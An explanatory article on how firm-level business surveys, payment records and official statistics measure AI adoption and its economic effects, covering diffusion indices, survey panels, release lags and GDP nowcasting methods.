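# Firm-level surveys as early indicators of AI's economic impact

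## What business surveys ask and why official statistics come later

A business survey is a short questionnaire that a statistical office, a central bank or a private company sends to a panel of firms at regular intervals. Managers report whether orders, output or staff numbers rose, fell or stayed the same, and what they expect over the next six or twelve months. In recent years many of these questionnaires have also included questions about whether the firm uses artificial intelligence (AI), how it has affected jobs and sales, and what the firm expects from it. Economists call answers like these soft data, and they call measured quantities such as payrolls, output and sales hard data. The distinction is a little blurred because the official US payroll figure also comes from a survey of employers, though those employers report a head count rather than an impression.

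Soft data, such as survey responses, can give an early indication of whether AI is changing the economy, but most of the hard data come later. In early December 2026, the US Census Bureau's newest count of firms that use AI is a few weeks old, while the newest official estimates of total factor productivity by industry describe 2024. Forecasters bridge such gaps with nowcasts, which estimate the present or very recent state of the economy before official figures are available, and they often use business surveys to make them.

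### The official timetable

Payroll employment is the quickest of the main US figures to appear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts jobs around the week that contains the 12th of the month and, according to BLS's *CES News Release Dates*, typically publishes the figure on the third Friday after that week ends. Gross domestic product (GDP) takes longer. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates each quarter's GDP three times, and its *Release Schedule* lists 29 October, 25 November and 23 December for the third quarter of 2026.

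Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so calculating it requires output data, and it comes out about a week after the first GDP estimate. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. For single industries, BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) also subtracts the contributions of energy, materials and purchased services. BLS therefore needs data on five kinds of input, which helps explain why these figures take longer. BLS's *Productivity* page lists the latest releases of both measures.

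The annual figures on firms' use of AI are also slow to appear. The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey goes to between 300,000 and 850,000 firms, and its long form has room for detailed questions on technology. But Goldschlag (2026) points out in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a study for the Economic Innovation Group, that the AI questions do not appear every year and that the answers are about two years old on release.

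| Statistic | Period | Publication date | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | November 2026 | 4 December 2026 | Three weeks after the survey week | BLS |
| GDP, advance estimate | Third quarter 2026 | 29 October 2026 | Four weeks | BEA |
| GDP, third estimate | Third quarter 2026 | 23 December 2026 | Twelve weeks | BEA |
| Labour productivity | Third quarter 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Five weeks | BLS |
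| TFP, private nonfarm business | 2025 | 19 March 2026 | Eleven weeks | BLS |
| TFP, major industries | 2024 | 19 December 2025 | Almost a year | BLS |
| TFP, detailed manufacturing industries | 2023 | 24 June 2026 | Almost two and a half years | BLS |
| AI use, Annual Business Survey | 2020–2022 | Autumn 2024 | About two years | Goldschlag |

A lag of a year or two matters more for AI than for most subjects. The industry TFP figures end in December 2024. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), the share of firms that reported using AI in the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey rose by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, over the year to September 2025.

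Official figures are also revised after they are first published. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) put growth in that quarter at an annual rate of 1.4% on 20 February 2026. Seven weeks later, BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) put it at 0.5%. For the first quarter of 2026, BEA published 2.0%, then 1.6%, then 2.1%. If AI were adding half a percentage point a year to growth, nobody could detect it in a single quarter's figure when revisions are this large.

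Agencies keep revising official statistics for years. BEA announced in its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) that its 30 September update would open to revision every quarter back to the start of 2021. BLS corrects its payroll series against a fuller count once a year. That correction was one reason BLS's *Revised Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2026) changed the 2024 industry figures three months after their release.

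A government shutdown can delay or cancel official statistics. During the 43-day shutdown of autumn 2025, the statistical agencies stopped most work. BEA cancelled its advance estimate of third-quarter GDP and published its first figure on 23 December (BEA, 2025). BLS issued no jobs report for October (TradingView, *Schedule for US economic data delayed by government shutdown*, 2025) and included the employers' October numbers in the November release. The third-quarter productivity figures came out two months late, on 8 January (The Productivity Institute, *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*, 2026). Surveys by private companies and the regional Federal Reserve Banks do not depend on a federal budget vote.

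Besides arriving late, official statistics on payrolls, GDP and productivity have no separate entry for AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another Federal Reserve note, compiles timely public indicators of AI's effects. It has to approximate AI's share of GDP growth by adding up software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracting imports. In the 2025 wave of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey, the Census Bureau plans to ask firms what they spend on AI. In mid-2026 the newest results from that survey were for 2023, so the first answers on AI spending are unlikely to be published before 2027.

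### How a diffusion index works

Most monthly business surveys boil their answers down to a diffusion index, a number that sums up how widespread a change is among firms. Suppose that 30% of firms report a rise in output, 50% no change and 20% a fall. The Institute for Supply Management, a US association of purchasing managers, takes the share that report a rise and adds half of the share that report no change, as ISM (2026) explains in its method notes:

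30 + ½ × 50 = 55

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York instead subtracts the falls from the rises:

30 − 20 = 10

Because the three shares add up to 100, the ISM figure always equals 50 plus half of the New York figure, here 50 + 5. A reading of 50 on the ISM scale or 0 on the New York scale means that as many firms report a rise as report a fall. In November 2026 the headline index in the New York Fed's *Empire State Manufacturing Survey* was 7.8, which would be 53.9 on the ISM scale.

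A purchasing managers' index (PMI) combines several of these numbers. ISM's manufacturing PMI is the plain average of five diffusion indices: new orders, production, employment, suppliers' delivery times and inventories. S&P Global's PMI uses the same five topics but gives new orders 30% of the weight and inventories 10%. The New York headline number comes from one separate question about general business conditions rather than from an average.

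The index does not measure the size of the changes. If the 30% of firms with rising employment each hired one person and the 20% with falling employment each closed a factory, the index would still be 55. It also does not show how many firms grew or shrank. An economy in which 10% of firms grow and 90% stay the same size scores 55, and so does one in which 55% grow and 45% shrink. This second omission makes AI's effects harder to detect, because AI could plausibly move work from some firms to others while barely changing the balance of rises and falls.

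The index also doesn't show why output or employment changed. In April 2026 ISM's production index was 53.4 and its employment index was 46.4, meaning that more factories were raising output than cutting it, and more were cutting staff than adding. These figures don't establish that AI or automation was the cause. The employment index had by then been below 50 for 31 months in a row, and because neither index measures how much output or how many jobs changed, the two together don't even show that output per worker rose.

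### Who answers, how often and how many

ISM sends its questions to purchasing and supply executives in the first part of each month, and most reply late in the month. ISM picks the panel so that each industry's weight matches its contribution to GDP. It does not publish the number of replies. S&P Global (2025) estimates 600 to 700 for ISM's manufacturing and services surveys combined, but it is a competitor, so the figure deserves some caution.

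S&P Global's panels have around 650 manufacturers and 500 service companies, and replies may come from finance chiefs and chief executives as well as purchasing managers. It also publishes "flash" results before all the replies are in. S&P Global's *Flash PMI shows faster growth in June* (2026) came out on 23 June, one day after the company stopped collecting answers. Flash figures use 80% to 90% of the eventual replies, and the final composite index has differed from the flash by 0.4 points on average, up or down.

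The regional Federal Reserve surveys are smaller. The New York Fed writes to the same pool of about 200 manufacturing executives in New York State, usually the president or chief executive, on the first day of each month. About 100 reply, most of them by the tenth, and the New York Fed publishes the results in the middle of the month. The executives report the change since the previous month and the direction they expect six months ahead. The Philadelphia Fed's older Business Outlook Survey uses the same questions and method for its own district.

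The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) samples about 1.2 million employer businesses, split into six panels of roughly 200,000 firms each (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). The panels take turns, each with two weeks to answer, so a given firm is surveyed every twelve weeks for a year. This rotation lets the bureau publish every two weeks without asking any firm more than four or five times. The form takes about nine minutes to complete, according to an estimate in the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). Only about 10% to 15% of firms respond, but that still yields around 20,000 replies in each two-week round.

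Since November 2025, the survey has asked whether a business used AI in any of its functions during the last two weeks, with a companion question about the next six months. The earlier question covered only AI use "in producing goods or services". The change of wording alone raised the AI use rate (the share of firms that answer yes) from 10% to 17%, so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

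Central banks run a different type of survey, which reaches fewer firms but more senior people. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on several of them. One is the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), which receives about 1,000 replies a month from US executives. Atlanta Fed staff recruit the executives by telephone, verify who they are and don't pay them, because paid online surveys of executives attract impostors. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Survey of Business Uncertainty* page, the core questions alternate monthly between sales and employment. Each executive gives five possible outcomes for the firm a year ahead, with a probability for each. The survey also includes one or more special questions, which were about AI in November 2025.

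The Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel (DMP) is a similar survey that receives about 2,500 replies a month from UK firms. More than 90% come from chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers, who report their firm's sales, prices, employment, wages and investment over the past year and what they expect for the year ahead. Several rounds since February 2025 have included questions about AI.

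Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, draws its survey panel from the official business register. Firms qualify if they have at least one employee or annual turnover above €12,500. The bank splits the panel into three groups and surveys one each month, which yields 8,000 to 9,000 replies a quarter. About 2,500 firms answered its AI questions in January 2026.

Duke University runs the CFO Survey with the Richmond and Atlanta Feds. It goes to financial executives every quarter, and several hundred usually reply.

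### Three meanings of "early"

People who call a survey an early indicator may mean that it has any of three properties, and it can have one without the others.

A business survey may be useful simply because it comes out before the official statistics. On 16 November 2026 the New York Fed reported that its index for the number of employees had reached 18.1, the highest since June 2022. BLS had scheduled the national payroll figures for the same month for 4 December, eighteen days later. The New York Fed's index, however, is based on responses from about 100 manufacturers in one state. Its earlier release has some value until the official figure comes out, and very little afterwards.

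A survey index may also turn before the thing it tracks, even when both cover the same period. ISM states that diffusion indices "have the properties of leading indicators". This is partly because a diffusion index measures change rather than level. If it falls from 60 to 52, output is most likely still rising even though the index has turned down.

Soto and colleagues treat BTOS as an early signal of AI's economic impact, based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies. In that history, tools first became better and cheaper, then firms invested in and adopted them, and only then did aggregate productivity measurably rise and the labour market change. If AI follows the same order, the AI use rate should climb well before the productivity statistics do. But adoption is necessary, not sufficient, for those later changes, so an early rise in the use rate doesn't show whether they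 will follow.

Lastly, a survey may collect information that exists in no other source. Payroll records can show that a firm has forty fewer clerks than a year ago, but not whether managers left those posts empty because of AI, weak orders or work moving abroad. Yotzov and colleagues justify asking executives by arguing that nobody, including technologists and professional forecasters, knows how AI will affect every part of the economy, but senior managers have some idea about their own part, and researchers can combine their answers. Those answers remain useful after the official figures are out. They are also the hardest to check because no other source has the same information, and Goldschlag expects them to become less reliable over time, since a firm that has used AI for years will find it harder to separate AI's effects from those of its other changes.

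### Any use, heavy use, and whom to count

An AI use rate, like a diffusion index, shows how widespread something is but not how large it is. A firm whose owner had a chatbot draft one letter last week and a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around AI agents may both answer yes. To tell them apart, a survey needs questions on intensity of use, meaning how many workers, hours, tasks or dollars are involved. In a survey of individual workers that Allen uses, 41% had used generative AI (the kind that writes text or makes images) at work as of November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms that use AI do so in just one to three business functions.

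The measured adoption rate also depends on how firms are weighted. A firm-weighted rate counts every firm equally, while an employment-weighted rate gives the share of workers whose employer uses AI. If an economy has 99 firms of ten workers each and one firm of 1,000 workers, and only the largest firm uses AI, the firm-weighted rate is 1% and the employment-weighted rate is about 50% (1,000 of 1,990 workers). Both rates are correct, but neither measures the share of workers who use AI themselves, which could be anywhere from almost zero to about 50%.

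In the real US economy, a small share of firms also holds most of the jobs. Allen reports that firms with 250 or more workers make up 0.9% of all firms and hold 56.2% of the jobs, while firms with fewer than 50 workers make up 95% of firms and hold 26.6% of the jobs. Large firms also use AI more, so the same BTOS question gave an AI use rate of 18% when counted by firm and 32% when weighted by employment in the winter of 2025–26, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

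At the end of 2025, BTOS put AI use at 18% and the SBU put it at 78%, a difference that has caused a good deal of confusion. Allen notes that the SBU rate is employment-weighted and thinks the mix of firm sizes probably explains a considerable share of the gap. But the Census Bureau's own reweighting raises the BTOS rate only to 32%, which covers 14 of the 60 points. Most of the other 46 must come from how the question is worded, who at the firm answers it, or which firms choose to reply.

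## Three views of what firms' answers about AI are worth

Two careful surveys differ by 60 percentage points, so it is fair to ask whether anyone should rely on firms' answers at all. Some economists think surveys work if senior executives answer them. Others would rather look at what firms buy and whom they pay. A third, more cautious view treats every answer as provisional until official statistics confirm it. Hardly anyone argues for this view outright, but one can build it from the work of economists at BEA and the Federal Reserve Board, who look for AI's effects in the national figures.

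### Ask the executives

Yotzov and colleagues propose surveying executives to forecast AI's effects. Nobody knows those effects across the whole economy, but each executive knows one firm, so the researchers combine their answers. Their argument also depends on the premise that recent trends, historical comparisons and economic models are all poor guides to what AI will do.

Economists often forecast by extending a trend, which works when the process behind it is stable, but AI is changing so quickly that even a sophisticated extrapolation can miss badly. Comparisons with electricity or the computer fail if AI transforms work faster and further than they did, as some observers expect. Yotzov and colleagues take no position on whether it will, but say the possibility calls for caution. Models' results vary enormously because good data for setting their assumptions about AI are scarce. Yotzov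 and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise US TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years, and Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, who thought generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 16% over ten years. TFP and labour productivity are different measures, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

The argument rests mainly on the claim that executives know their own firms. A finance chief knows which AI contracts the firm has signed, whether last year's trial saved anyone time, and which vacancies the firm plans to leave unfilled. She also helps make those decisions, so her forecast partly reflects the firm's plans. If she sits on the SBU or DMP panel, she has practice at year-ahead forecasts. She has little reason to mislead anyone. Nobody pays her to answer, and Yotzov and colleagues think panel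 members take part to share their views, see the results and maintain their relationship with the central bank.

Adding up firms' answers can give a misleading picture of the whole economy. If some executives guess too high and others too low, the errors largely cancel in a big panel. But if most of them have read the same excited forecasts about AI, their errors will be in the same direction, and a bigger panel won't help. The total can also be wrong when every answer is right. If ten shops each correctly expect AI to win them customers from shops outside the survey, adding up their gains overstates the gain to the economy. Yotzov and colleagues note that their panels can't include firms that don't exist yet, and that their surveys don't ask executives how higher incomes or lower prices across the economy would affect employment.

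In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) add a different argument for surveying firms. Payroll and revenue records don't show why a firm's figures changed, so an economist who has only those records must deduce how much of the change was due to AI. Executives can give their own judgement of AI's share, which economists call attribution.

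Near the end of 2025 Baslandze and colleagues put such questions to 734 financial executives. For revenue, total employment and other outcomes, each executive chose one of seven bands, from a fall of more than 10% to a rise of more than 10%, to describe the change due to AI alone. Separate answers for revenue and employment let the researchers calculate AI's effect on revenue per employee. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 2% and cut its staff by 1%, the effect is about 3%:

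2 − (−1) = 3

That calculation works even if a recession reduced the firm's revenue that year, because the executive has already excluded the recession's effect.

The strongest argument for this approach is that it can pick up effects too small for official statistics to show, however quickly the figures are published. The executives expected AI to reduce total US employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, and Baslandze and colleagues note that a change of that size may be hard to detect in aggregate data. Researchers also rank occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or help with, but these rankings don't show whether employers want fewer people in the occupation or more. Baslandze and colleagues therefore asked executives which work AI would replace and which it would improve.

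*AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), a column on the same survey, adds the practical reason that policy debates are going on now and real-time evidence from users can inform them. It also accepts that much depends on whether executives foresee things correctly. The *AI Survey Appendix* to the paper therefore checks year-ahead forecasts of several ordinary business variables. The check is sensible, although skill at forecasting ordinary variables may not carry over to AI.

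### Watch what firms do

The US company Ramp sells corporate cards and software for paying bills, so it can see what its customers buy. When Ramp (2025) introduced an index of AI adoption, its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, argued that surveys tend to undercount a new technology when the questions are unclear or adoption is moving quickly. His main example was the Census Bureau's old question about using AI to produce goods or services. He objected that it made respondents "draw an arbitrary line" when deciding whether to count a chatbot that answers customers or engineers who write code with AI.

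Ramp's index uses payment records instead of survey answers. It covers bills and card payments from more than 30,000 businesses, which Ramp searches by merchant name and line item, and it counts a business as an adopter in any month in which the business paid for an AI product. In Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Kharazian supports his criticism with the bureau's own explanation for changing its question. The bureau found that some respondents first answered no, then later in the interview described using AI in hiring, accounting or project management.

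Payment records also avoid the risk that people misreport their AI use, which rewording survey questions cannot remove. Allen suggests that the direction of this bias has changed. When generative AI was new and companies were worried about security, employees and managers may have been reluctant to admit to using it. More recently, senior leaders may have felt pressure to report using it as proof that they are pursuing efficiency. Allen says that researchers still need to find out whether this matters much. But if he is right, surveys would have shown AI use rising between 2023 and 2025 even if actual use had not changed. Those who prefer records of behaviour can fairly say that this makes the trend in survey results less reliable, and forecasters often trust the trend more than the level.

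Others who hold this view use different records. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI Use by Small Businesses* tracks payments to AI services from the bank's small-business accounts from 2019 to 2025. The bank calls this "an objective measure of adoption behavior" and thinks surveys would struggle to reveal the same patterns. Goldschlag thinks purchases are perhaps the most direct measure of whether firms use AI. He also describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have sorted conversations with their own AI systems by type of task, which gives a view of how AI is used that a questionnaire could hardly match.

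Records of behaviour can also be used to estimate AI's effects. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, uses Ramp's data to follow each firm's spending from 2021 to 2025 on freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, and on the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Firms that relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 had more to gain from replacing them. Stevens, who directs applied sciences at Ramp, compares changes in those firms' spending with changes at firms that relied on freelancers less. He treats the difference as the effect of AI, so no executive has to judge it. The method assumes that the two groups were following similar trends before ChatGPT, and Stevens acknowledges a possible problem with that assumption. He also cautions that the pattern is within firms and doesn't show that AI reduces employment overall.

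Records from the payroll company ADP show whom its clients employ but not whether they use AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose study Goldschlag summarises, therefore combined those records with scores for each occupation's exposure to AI. The employment figures are observed, but the link to AI is inferred from the kind of job.

Analysts who use spending data have to decide what counts as AI. Stevens counts only OpenAI and Anthropic as AI providers because he could not separate AI from everything else that firms buy from Google, Meta and Microsoft. But an analyst applies the same definition to every firm, while BTOS respondents each apply their own.

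The usual objection is that a payment company's customers are not typical of US businesses. Kharazian calls the criticism fair, and Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) describes its customers as more "tech-forward" than other US businesses. Ramp replies that its index misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, so actual adoption is probably even higher. That holds for Ramp's own customers but doesn't follow for US businesses as a whole, because the unusual customers push the estimate up while the unrecorded use pushes it down, and Ramp's records alone can't show which effect is larger. Goldschlag argues that data of this kind can't show national trends until someone reweights them to match the population of firms. He adds that a private company can stop publishing its figures whenever doing so no longer benefits it.

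### Hold the answers against official measures

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, write that it took about 13 years from then to reach a consensus on how information technology (IT) had affected US growth. Their account of those years offers the best support for treating firms' answers about AI as provisional.

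Part of the delay came from waiting for more years of data, and part from flaws in the statistics. In 1996 BEA introduced output measures that account for buyers switching between goods, and in 1999 it began to count software as investment. BLS improved its price measures for IT equipment. The production and use of IT also sped up. Economists eventually agreed that IT production had been the dominant source of TFP growth from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s, and that IT production and investment together had supplied more than a quarter of economic growth. But they found little evidence of spillovers, meaning extra productivity gains beyond those from the equipment itself.

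A 1987 survey of managers would very likely have found, correctly, that computers mattered. But it could not have shown where in the economy the gains would arise or how large they would be. National accounts can do that better because they cover all industries with common definitions and record one firm's sales gain alongside its rival's loss. An executive who estimates AI's effect on her own firm can't check her estimate against rivals' losses in this way.

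Highfill and Samuels start from the premise that if AI is a transformative technology, its impact should be evident in BEA's accounts. Their second paper, *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compares firms' predictions of their AI use with what they later reported. According to BEA's summary of that work, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, forecasters of AI's economic impact should take account of how uncertain and inconsistent business expectations have been. Highfill and Samuels do not go as far as saying that surveys are useless or that anyone should wait for the accounts to show an effect. BEA also allows, in *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact*, that effects might be visible in firms and industries before they reach national statistics.

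Economists at the Federal Reserve Board take a similar view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think that AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. But they find its effects on jobs and productivity hard to see so far in aggregate data, and they attribute most of the recent pickup in productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI. A monitoring guide by Federal Reserve staff (2026) contrasts financial markets, which have reacted strongly to news about AI, with output and labour data, which show only limited signs of transformation. These economists would say a transformation has started when it shows up in labour market and productivity data. None of them treats the current lack of such evidence as proof that AI will disappoint.

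The case for waiting has a weakness that its likely supporters document themselves, which is that the official check on surveys depends on surveys, at least for now. Because the national accounts don't single out AI, Highfill and Samuels used firms' answers to the Annual Business Survey and BTOS to identify the industries that use it heavily. In their main analysis, sectors that ranked high on AI use in 2022 had faster TFP growth afterwards, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when they ranked sectors by the 2018 answers.

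Waiting for an effect to appear in the economic accounts also has a drawback, because it may take a long time. The San Francisco Fed (2026) notes that electricity needed a grid, redesigned factories and retrained workers before it produced sustained gains in productivity growth, and asks whether AI will take as long. Official statisticians may detect the gains sooner this time. Ron Jarmin, who was the Census Bureau's deputy director in 2019, writes in *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* that they are "in much better shape than in 1999". He points to richer linked records on firms and workers and to the AI questions already in several surveys. But even good accounts may miss tools that firms get free or bundled with other software, a problem that Highfill and Samuels list. So if the accounts show no effect, that is weak evidence against what firms report, but a clear effect in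 the expected industries would be strong evidence for it.

All of this relies on comparisons with earlier technologies, which Yotzov and colleagues advise using with care. If AI spreads much faster than computers did, we can infer little from the 13-year wait about when to expect confirmation.

### The questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence can at least partly answer.

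- Do business surveys add early information? An earlier publication date is not enough. A forecaster with the survey has to do better than one who has only the other data available that day. PMIs and the regional Federal Reserve surveys have run long enough for such a test. BTOS has asked about AI only since September 2023, so for now the record of the older questions has to stand in for that of the new ones.

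- Do respondents know whether their firm uses AI? Yotzov and colleagues think executives have the best view, but Goldschlag reports that researchers disagree on whether they know more than the junior staff who may fill in official forms. Employees may use a chatbot without telling anyone. In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), the economists consider whether hidden use explains why worker surveys found so much more AI than the Census Bureau did, and they mostly blame measurement instead. Another option is to ask workers. Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, found that output grew more strongly where workers reported more AI use, and that BTOS data by industry did not reproduce the pattern. Their BTOS measure did not vary by state, however, so the difference may come from coarser data and not from ill-informed respondents.

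- Can executives separate AI's effects from everything else? To do so, an executive has to imagine the same firm without AI, and Goldschlag expects that to become harder the longer a firm uses it. Comparisons between groups of firms, like the one Stevens makes, avoid the act of imagination but need groups that would otherwise have moved alike.

- Do firms' predictions come true? Yotzov and colleagues rely on their panels' record in forecasting sales and employment. Firms have years of practice at that and very little at predicting AI's effects. The three-year forecasts that executives made around the end of 2025 fall due only at the end of 2028. US employees who answered the same questions expected AI to add jobs at their firms, while executives expected it to cut them, so at least one group is likely to be wrong.

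- Does behaviour show more than answers do? A payment proves that a firm bought something, but not that anybody used it or why. An answer can cover reasons and plans, which are hard to verify. The most direct test would compare both for the same firms. Goldschlag proposes that the Census Bureau link firms' answers about AI to its records of their employees, and that AI companies share customer data with the statistical agencies under strict privacy rules. Without such links, researchers mostly have to compare what one set of firms reports with what a different set of firms buys.

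## Do business surveys run ahead of official statistics?

Business surveys do run ahead of official GDP statistics, usually by a modest margin that is widest early in the quarter. A nowcast converts firms' answers into an estimate of growth, using the past relation between those answers and GDP. Nobody has yet been able to work out such a conversion for answers about AI.

### From a PMI reading to a growth estimate

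The simplest nowcast is a one-line regression. An economist plots GDP growth against the PMI for many past quarters and fits the line that lies closest to the points. Koenig (2002), in *Using the Purchasing Managers’ Index to Assess the Economy’s Strength*, a study for the Dallas Fed, did this for the quarters from late 1983 to early 2002. With growth as an annual rate in per cent, his equation is:

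GDP growth = 0.27 × (PMI − 39.58) + 0.06 × (change in PMI)

The PMI here is a weighted average over five months, with the most weight on the first month of the quarter. Koenig needs this average because GDP growth compares a whole quarter's output with that of the quarter before. The last term was too small to distinguish from zero, so we can ignore it. If the PMI averages 52, the estimate is:

0.27 × (52 − 39.58) = 3.4

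In the equation, each extra point on the PMI adds about a quarter of a percentage point to predicted GDP growth. The equation's typical error was 1.86 percentage points, so growth would fall outside a range of 1.5% to 5.2% in roughly one quarter out of three. Over the whole period, the PMI accounted for a third of the variation in GDP growth.

The 39.58 in the equation is the PMI reading at which GDP stops growing. It is lower than the threshold many people assume, which is 50, where as many purchasing managers report a rise as a fall. Koenig found that factory output stops growing at about 47 and GDP at about 40, and ISM put the GDP threshold at 42.7 at the time. Manufacturing fluctuates more than services, so the rest of the economy can keep growing while factory output falls slightly.

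A regression corrects for any steady bias in the answers. If purchasing managers were always ten points too gloomy, the fitted threshold would be ten points lower and the nowcast would be just as good. But the correction depends on the years used to fit the regression. ISM (2019) equated the August 2019 reading of 49.1 with GDP growth of 1.8%, while Koenig's equation gives 2.6%.

### How a nowcast weighs a survey against other data

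Most modern nowcasts use dozens or hundreds of series. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, developed the approach that several central banks have since adopted. It relies on the fact that orders, jobs, sales and survey answers tend to rise and fall together. The model assumes that one or two hidden "common factors" drive this shared movement. With a single factor, it comes down to two equations:

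each monthly series = its average + its loading × factor + its own noise

GDP growth = a + b × factor

A series' loading measures how strongly it moves with the factor. On any given day, some series run up to last month and others stop two months earlier. A statistical procedure called the Kalman filter estimates the factor from the figures that are available and gives no weight to those that are missing. It also produces an expected value for every figure still to come. When the actual figure arrives, the nowcast moves:

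change in nowcast = weight × (actual − expected)

A strong survey raises the nowcast only if it is stronger than the model predicted. The weight given to the difference depends on how closely the survey series follows the common factor and how much information about the quarter the model already includes.

The New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* for 11 August 2017 lists these numbers for each release. The table shows the main survey results for two quarters. Effects are in percentage points of annual growth and may differ slightly from weight times surprise because the published weights are rounded.

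| Survey and month | Quarter being estimated | Expected | Actual | Weight | Effect on nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empire State, July | Third | 20.2 | 9.8 | 0.015 | −0.152 |
| Philadelphia Fed, July | Third | 27.0 | 19.5 | 0.013 | −0.096 |
| ISM manufacturing PMI, July | Third | 55.9 | 56.3 | 0.100 | +0.042 |
| ISM non-manufacturing index, July | Third | 56.5 | 53.9 | 0.011 | −0.029 |
| ISM manufacturing PMI, June | Second | 55.8 | 57.8 | 0.023 | +0.046 |
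| Empire State, July | Second | 20.2 | 9.8 | 0.000 | −0.004 |

The Empire State index of 9.8 meant that more manufacturers reported better conditions than worse ones, but it lowered the third-quarter nowcast by 0.15 points because the model had forecast 20.2. Together, the New York and Philadelphia surveys lowered the nowcast by about 0.25 points that week. Strong June figures for housing starts and building permits added 0.34 points, so the nowcast ended the week higher.

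Surveys also lose weight in the model as hard data come in. The July PMI came out on 1 August, when almost no hard data about the third quarter existed, and had a weight of 0.100. The June PMI had a weight of only 0.023 for the second quarter. When it came out on 3 July, the model already had payrolls, factory output and retail sales for April and May. The July Empire State survey had no weight for the second quarter, partly because July falls outside that quarter.

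In most weeks, surveys have little effect on the New York Fed's GDP nowcast. When the nowcast for the third quarter of 2025 rose from 2.08% to 2.10% in mid-September, investingLive's *New York Fed GDP Nowcast edges higher to 2.1%* (2025) reported that the New York and Philadelphia surveys had essentially cancelled each other out.

### The record before the pandemic

Koenig also tested whether the PMI adds anything to the other data a forecaster has on the same day. He estimated GDP growth from payrolls, retail sales and industrial production for 1980 to early 2002, using only figures published within a week of the quarter's end. Adding the two latest PMI readings improved the estimates. With the other data unchanged, a one-point rise in the PMI in the last month went with about 0.26 points more GDP growth. The effect was still 0.21 points when he waited two more weeks for complete sales and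 output figures. Only the change in the PMI mattered in this test, although its level matters when the PMI is used alone. Koenig concluded that the PMI picks up changes of pace late in the quarter that the first estimates of jobs, sales and output miss.

Giannone and colleagues set a harder test than fitting an equation to past data. Their model had to estimate growth in each quarter from 1995 to 2004 using only earlier data, and they compared it with a naive forecast of constant growth. Using about 200 series, just after the first jobs report of the quarter's second month, the model had a mean squared error 0.91 times that of the naive forecast. The ratio for professional forecasters was 0.94. Because the errors are squared, the model's typical miss was only about 5% smaller than the naive forecast's. For the next quarter, the model did worse than the naive forecast, with a ratio of 1.05.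 Surveys and other monthly data thus helped estimate growth early in the current quarter but were of little use for forecasting the next.

Giannone and colleagues also tracked how the nowcast's accuracy changed with each data release. It improved most with a group of releases that combined the Philadelphia Fed's survey with housing construction figures. That survey is the first release each month to describe the current month. Industrial production came out a little earlier but described the previous month, and it added almost nothing. The researchers explain that in the extreme case where two series carry exactly the same information, all the improvement is attributed to the one released first. Surveys can therefore be valuable to a nowcast because they are early, even if they are no more accurate than hard data.

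However, the survey was not enough by itself. In the first month of a quarter, the model did worse than the naive forecast. It did better only after the jobs report came out early in the second month, providing the first hard data about the quarter.

One weakness of this test is its use of revised data, which forecasters at the time did not have. Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2013), in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*, repeated the exercise for 1995 to 2010 with the figures available on each date. They also listed when each release appeared relative to the end of the month, using January 2011 as the example. The Philadelphia Fed's survey came out ten days before the month ended. The PMI came out three days after the month ended, payrolls seven days after, industrial production 14, and exports and imports 43.

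Bańbura and colleagues compared a full model of 24 series, including surveys, with a small model of five hard series: GDP, industrial production, income, retail sales and employment. The small model was less accurate at every point from the start of the quarter until the GDP release, and they credit the surveys for the full model's advantage. But the small model also lacked housing, trade and price data, so surveys may not account for the whole difference.

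Lahiri and Monokroussos (2013) found in *Nowcasting US GDP* that the ISM indices improve nowcasts at the start of the month, when they are released before the other monthly indicators. They also found that ISM's newer index for non-manufacturing firms had become increasingly important. This fits the decline in manufacturing's share of US GDP from 27% in 1960 to 16% in 2000 (Koenig) and 12% in 2019 (ISM).

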